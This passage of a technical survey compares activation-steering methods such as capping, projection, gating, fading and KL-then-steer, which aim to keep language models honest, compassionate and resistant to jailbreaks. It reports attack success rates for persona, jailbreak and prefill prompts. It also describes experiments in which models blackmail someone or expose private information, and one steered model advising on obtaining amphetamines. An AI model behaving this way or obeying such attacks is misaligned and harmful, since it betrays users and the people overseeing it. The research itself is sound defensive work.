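The most direct way to keep the model within its normal range would be to steer along the curved path that natural activations follow, as Wurgaft and colleagues did with days of the week, but this requires a map of that path. Most practical methods need only a direction and some idea of which positions along it are normal.

Activation capping is a simple example. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed it to stop chatbots slipping out of their usual helpful character. They prompted three open models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the activations. The average activation when a model answers as itself, minus the average when it plays a character, gives a direction that they call the Assistant Axis. With $v$ as that direction scaled to length one and $\tau$ as the cap, the method changes an activation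 $h$ to

$$h' = h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along the axis. If the position is at or above $\tau$, nothing changes. If it is 3 below $\tau$, the formula adds $3v$, which brings it up to $\tau$.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings using the same tests, so the figures may slightly overstate capping's benefits. Without capping, such prompts drew harmful replies 65–89% of the time across the three models, so after a 60% cut they would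 still draw them at least a quarter of the time.

The cap is also less selective than the formula suggests. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions in a large sample of ordinary and in-character answers, which they report is close to the average for ordinary answers. Many normal activations therefore probably fall below $\tau$ and are shifted slightly.

Capping is mainly meant to prevent drift during conversations. In conversations of up to 15 turns, models moved away from the Assistant end of the axis when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI, but moved little when the user wanted help with code or writing. The drift doesn't seem to compound. The latest user message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it matters more than the model's previous position.

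They replayed a few conversations that had gone badly, this time with capping. Llama had originally endorsed a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, but with capping it recognised them as signs of serious distress. These case studies give no failure rates, and the user's replayed messages don't respond to the model's new replies. The main results compare capping only with the unmodified model, so they don't show whether a system prompt or fine-tuning would work as well.

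### Setting the strength for each token

Other methods calculate a separate push for every activation. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the strongest push that keeps the activation within the normal range for the desired behaviour.

They first collect activations from prompts on which the model does and doesn't show that behaviour, and compute a difference-of-means vector $v$. They then compress the activations to a few main directions, which retain 40% of the variation. In this smaller space they measure how far an activation $x$ lies from the group that shows the behaviour, using the Mahalanobis distance:

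$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average and $\Sigma$ its covariance, so a step counts as longer in directions where the group varies little. The limit $\varepsilon$ is set so that 95% of the group's own activations fall within it. The system uses the largest steering strength $\alpha$ that keeps the steered activation within $\varepsilon$, which it finds by solving a quadratic equation. If no strength gets that close, it uses the one that gets closest.

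Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On three open-ended tasks, its average score was 0.55, where 1 means that steering corrected every answer that lacked the target behaviour. Steering at fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 scored 0.32 and 0.27. Perplexity was similar, at 4.7 for the method, 4.3 for strength 1 and 4.6 for strength 1.5.

The advantage didn't extend to every task. On refusal, the fixed strength of 1 scored 0.84 and the adaptive method 0.86, and the fixed strength had lower perplexity. Adapting the strength doesn't guarantee stability. MERA, an earlier adaptive method, made Llama 3.1 8B collapse on the refusal task, with a perplexity of 27.5 against 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering. But the researchers had calibrated MERA on a spam-detection task, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

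An activation can pass the distance check and still be abnormal in other respects. The check leaves out the 60% of variation lost in compression, and it relies on an average and a covariance. Finlayson and colleagues found that models process synthetic activations differently from natural ones even when their average and covariance match. Fluent output can also be unsafe. In one example, the method steered Gemma 2 2B into telling a user which symptoms to report to a doctor to obtain amphetamines. The tests covered only single replies and compared the method only with other steering methods.

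Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, leave an activation alone if it is already on the right side of a boundary. They train a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers, for example, which gives a direction $\hat v$ and a boundary $m$. If an activation's position $\rho$ along that direction is below $m$, the system applies one of two corrections:

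$$\text{target: } h' = h + (s-\rho)\,\hat v \qquad\qquad \text{mirror: } h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v$$

The first moves the activation to a chosen position $s$ among the honest activations. With $\alpha = 1$, the second reflects the activation across the boundary, so activations further into the dishonest side move a greater distance.

A simplified one-dimensional example shows how these designs differ. Suppose unwanted activations average 2, wanted ones average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the boundary between them is at 6. The table shows where each method would move activations that start at 1, 5 and 9.

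| Method | From 1 | From 5 | From 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push of 8 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Capping at 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| In-Distribution Steering | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Target projection at 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Mirror projection | 11 | 7 | 9 |

The fixed push moves an activation that was already fine to 3.5 standard deviations above the target average. In-Distribution Steering keeps activations within the normal range but moves every one to the edge of it, and an answer whose activations are all at the edge is itself unusual.

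### Results over several turns and in new settings

Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that told them to hide their mistakes or dismiss upset users. A fixed push and both projection methods largely restored honesty and compassion. But the fixed push lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, even at its best setting, while mirror projection preserved ability best.

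Target projection did nearly as well, except when it steered Llama towards honesty. In that model, activations from neutral text lay near or below the boundary, so the system also steered text that had nothing to do with honesty. Such a boundary protects ordinary text only if its activations fall on the side that isn't steered, which a developer has to check for each model and behaviour.

The multi-turn tests used 20 five-turn conversations about a concealed failure and 40 ten-turn conversations with a distressed user. On Llama, all three methods kept the wanted trait throughout. Coherence declined over the ten turns under the fixed push but held up under both projection methods. Repetition was highest under the fixed push and lowest under mirror projection. This is good evidence that selective steering limits how much damage builds up, though the conversations were at most half as long as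 the 20-turn ones in which Xenos and colleagues saw fluency collapse.

The honesty vector also worked in settings it wasn't built for. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target projection and 75.5% with mirror projection. In a version of the deception game Among Us, steering only the players whose role is to deceive raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with target projection and 80% with mirror projection. The vector also raised honesty in a copy of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

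In the main tests, steering had to match an honest system prompt used without steering, so a developer who controls the prompt can do at least about as well with a prompt alone. Steering is useful in these tests because an attacker controls the prompt. Earlier studies found that prompting and fine-tuning beat steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of that gap to poor training data and a poor choice of layer, but only a direct comparison on the same tasks could confirm this. They also leave refusal to future work, so we don't know whether their methods avoid the loss of safety that Goyal and Daumé found on disguised requests.

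Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the sharp boundary with a gradual one. A classifier estimates the probability $g$ that an activation belongs to the unwanted behaviour, and the system mixes the original activation with the steered version $T(h)$ in that proportion:

$$h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h)$$

The gate works with any steering method, and the researchers trained it on only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They compared methods at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, toxicity was 29.4% without steering, 14.2% with ordinary vector steering and 9.8% with the gate added. On Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 18.5%, 4.5% and 3.5%. These tests used single completions and again compared the gate with other steering methods.

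### Letting the push fade

A developer can also limit the disturbance by steering strongly at the start and then letting go. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, sets the strength at step $t$ to

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1+\omega t)^k}$$

where $\omega$ and $k$ control how quickly it falls. With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the strength is 400 at the first token, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. Xie used this schedule to make Gemma 2 models reason step by step. At a high constant strength, the smaller model wrote "Since Since Since" and never reached an answer. Slower fading with $k$ at 1 or 2 also lowered accuracy.

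On GSM8K, fading steering with a single learned feature raised the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 5.8% to 16.8%. Adding the word "Since" to the prompt instead raised it to 16.4%, and eight worked examples raised it to 27.2%. The 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 49.1% with steering, 53.9% with the word "First" added to the prompt, and 69.6% with worked examples. The steering seems to have done little more than make the model start with a good opening word.

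Fading the steering over the course of a reply might suit refusal, since Finlayson and colleagues got a full refusal by steering only the first token. It wouldn't help with an answer that starts well and becomes dangerous later, because almost no steering remains by then. Xie didn't test safety behaviour or long conversations.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

Instead of making the disturbance smaller, a developer can train the model to work normally despite it. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, introduced an early method of this kind, called KL-then-steer. It has three steps:

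1. Build many steering vectors from sentences about concepts such as crime or anger, contrasted with harmless ones such as tennis.
2. Fine-tune the model on ordinary prompts. At most training steps, or at some chosen share of them, add a random vector at a random strength and train the steered model to give the same next-token probabilities as the original, unsteered model. On the remaining steps, train without steering.
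3. Steer the resulting model in normal use.

The second step minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x, v)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the text so far and $v$ the steering vector. A model that learned this perfectly for all text would ignore steering altogether and be no safer for it. The method works because the training prompts are ordinary questions, and the lesson doesn't fully carry over to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

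The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The prefill attack starts the model's reply with the opening of a harmful answer.

| Setup | Steering strength | Jailbreaks that worked | Prefill attacks that worked | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original model | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original model | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
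| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Cautious system prompt | 0 | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
| Fine-tuning for harmlessness | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer plus fine-tuning | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

The training recovered about four-fifths of the helpfulness lost to steering at a strength of 0.5, but only about a quarter at 0.75. The paper's headline figure is a 44% reduction in successful jailbreaks from combining steering with fine-tuning, but the fall from 20.3% to 13.5% in these results is a one-third reduction.

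The model fine-tuned for harmlessness was as helpful as the one using KL-then-steer alone at a strength of 0.5, and it resisted more attacks of both kinds. The system prompt stopped the most jailbreaks, but only by making the model refuse many harmless requests. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is a useful addition to fine-tuning, not a replacement for it.

They also steered the original model only when a separate classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe. This gave a trade-off comparable to that of KL-then-steer without a classifier. The classifier flagged none of the prompts in the helpfulness test, so steering couldn't lower that score. This method required a second model about as large as the first.

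The training transferred to a new task. With the same vector against sycophancy, the trained model chose the user's suggested answer less often than the original model and answered more questions correctly. A system prompt against sycophancy helped less. But the helpfulness test consists of short exchanges, so neither result shows whether the training prevents damage from building up.

### Training under a constraint

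*GrammarRL* applies a similar idea to constrained decoding, where a mask can leave a model with a legal but bad opening. It trains the model to prefer legal openings that lead to good answers. For example, the model learns to prefer "major", which leads to "major success", over "real", which leads to "real disaster".

For each input $x$, the model writes three answers under the mask, and a search for high-probability answers adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each answer $y$ without the mask:

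$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log \pi_0(y\mid x)}{|y|\,\sigma_1} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log \pi_0(x\mid y)}{|x|\,\sigma_2}$$

The first term is high if the answer is likely given the input. The second is high if the input is likely given the answer, which penalises vague answers that would fit almost anything. The divisors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ put the two terms on the same scale. Reinforcement learning then makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of the other three, and less likely if it scores below. No step requires a correct answer written by a person.

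On Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over picking the most likely legal token without training. The tasks were sign-language transcription, topic classification and finding names in text. The smallest model's transcription score rose from 34.2 to 57.0. But for finding names, untrained models did better with beam search, which tracks several candidate answers at once and took about three times as much computation. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 with beam search, compared with 78.7 for the trained model.

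Both parts of the score were necessary. Training with only the second part lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score for finding names from 75.2 to 59.7. A developer has to repeat the training whenever the grammar changes. The outputs were short and structured, and the comparisons don't include ordinary fine-tuning because the method targets tasks without labelled answers.

### How close this comes to DAgger

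KL-then-steer and GrammarRL each reproduce part of DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that the learner itself reaches.

In KL-then-steer, the original model acts as the expert by supplying the full next-token probabilities at every position. But the text comes from a dataset, so the model trains on ordinary text with abnormal activations. It never trains on continuing the odd text that it might write while steered, which is where errors would compound. Training would cover that text if the steered model wrote the answers and the original model supplied the target probabilities for each token. Even then, the original model would be a poor expert on jailbreaks, because the developer wants to change how it responds to them.

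GrammarRL trains the model on answers it wrote under the mask, so the training covers situations that the model itself reaches. But no expert labels the correct token at each step. Instead, a frozen copy of the model gives each answer one score, which is only a proxy for quality. DAgger's guarantee requires both the learner's own situations and an expert's labels, so it covers neither method.

It isn't clear how much it helps to train with the intervention active. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained one version of their gate on activations already steered at earlier layers, and another on unsteered activations. The two performed about equally well, which suggests that training on unsteered activations does little harm in single completions. But McKenzie and colleagues found that training a model to correct itself without steering didn't make its corrections more successful when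 it was steered.

### Selecting the model's own text

A developer can avoid forcing the model's output by letting it write several continuations and keeping one with the desired property. Backtracking methods such as VGB do something similar token by token. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested the selection approach on whole sentences of reasoning, in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information.

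The researchers wanted to discourage such behaviour by adding a sentence that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. For the inserted versions, they used sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in a different run. For the resampled version, they had the model write a batch of candidates for the next sentence and kept those closest to the intended meaning.

Inserted sentences barely changed how often the models blackmailed or exposed someone, while resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan in the next stretch of reasoning 67% of the time, compared with 62–65% for inserted ones. The models may therefore have reacted to inserted text at first, then returned to their original plan. Macar and colleagues report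 that models often ignored or quickly overrode inserted sentences that didn't fit.

Another explanation is that the resampled sentences were more specific than the handwritten ones. A doubt written for the particular situation may contain a better argument than a general one, whoever wrote it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to insert handwritten sentences that are just as specific.

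Inserted text can also work better than this experiment suggests. In other tests on reasoning models, fixed reminders inserted at random points in the reasoning usually changed behaviour more than resampling did, and they added to the effect of a carefully optimised prompt. But the resampling in those tests only removed unwanted phrases and didn't select for a wanted meaning, so the model could express the same plan in different words. Macar and colleagues also found that some ideas, especially plans, kept returning after they were removed, and that keeping them out took repeated resampling.

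Resampling requires several generations for each sentence it replaces, and it can select only sentences the model would already write some of the time. If the model never writes a sentence that questions its plan, the developer has no such sentence to select. The experiment measured the effect on the model's final decision, but only in two similar scenarios, and it didn't compare resampling with prompting or fine-tuning.

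Text that resembles a model's normal output can also lead it to a wrong answer. In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and collected reasoning that led to that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of this reasoning into new runs without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and usually no single sentence caused the change.
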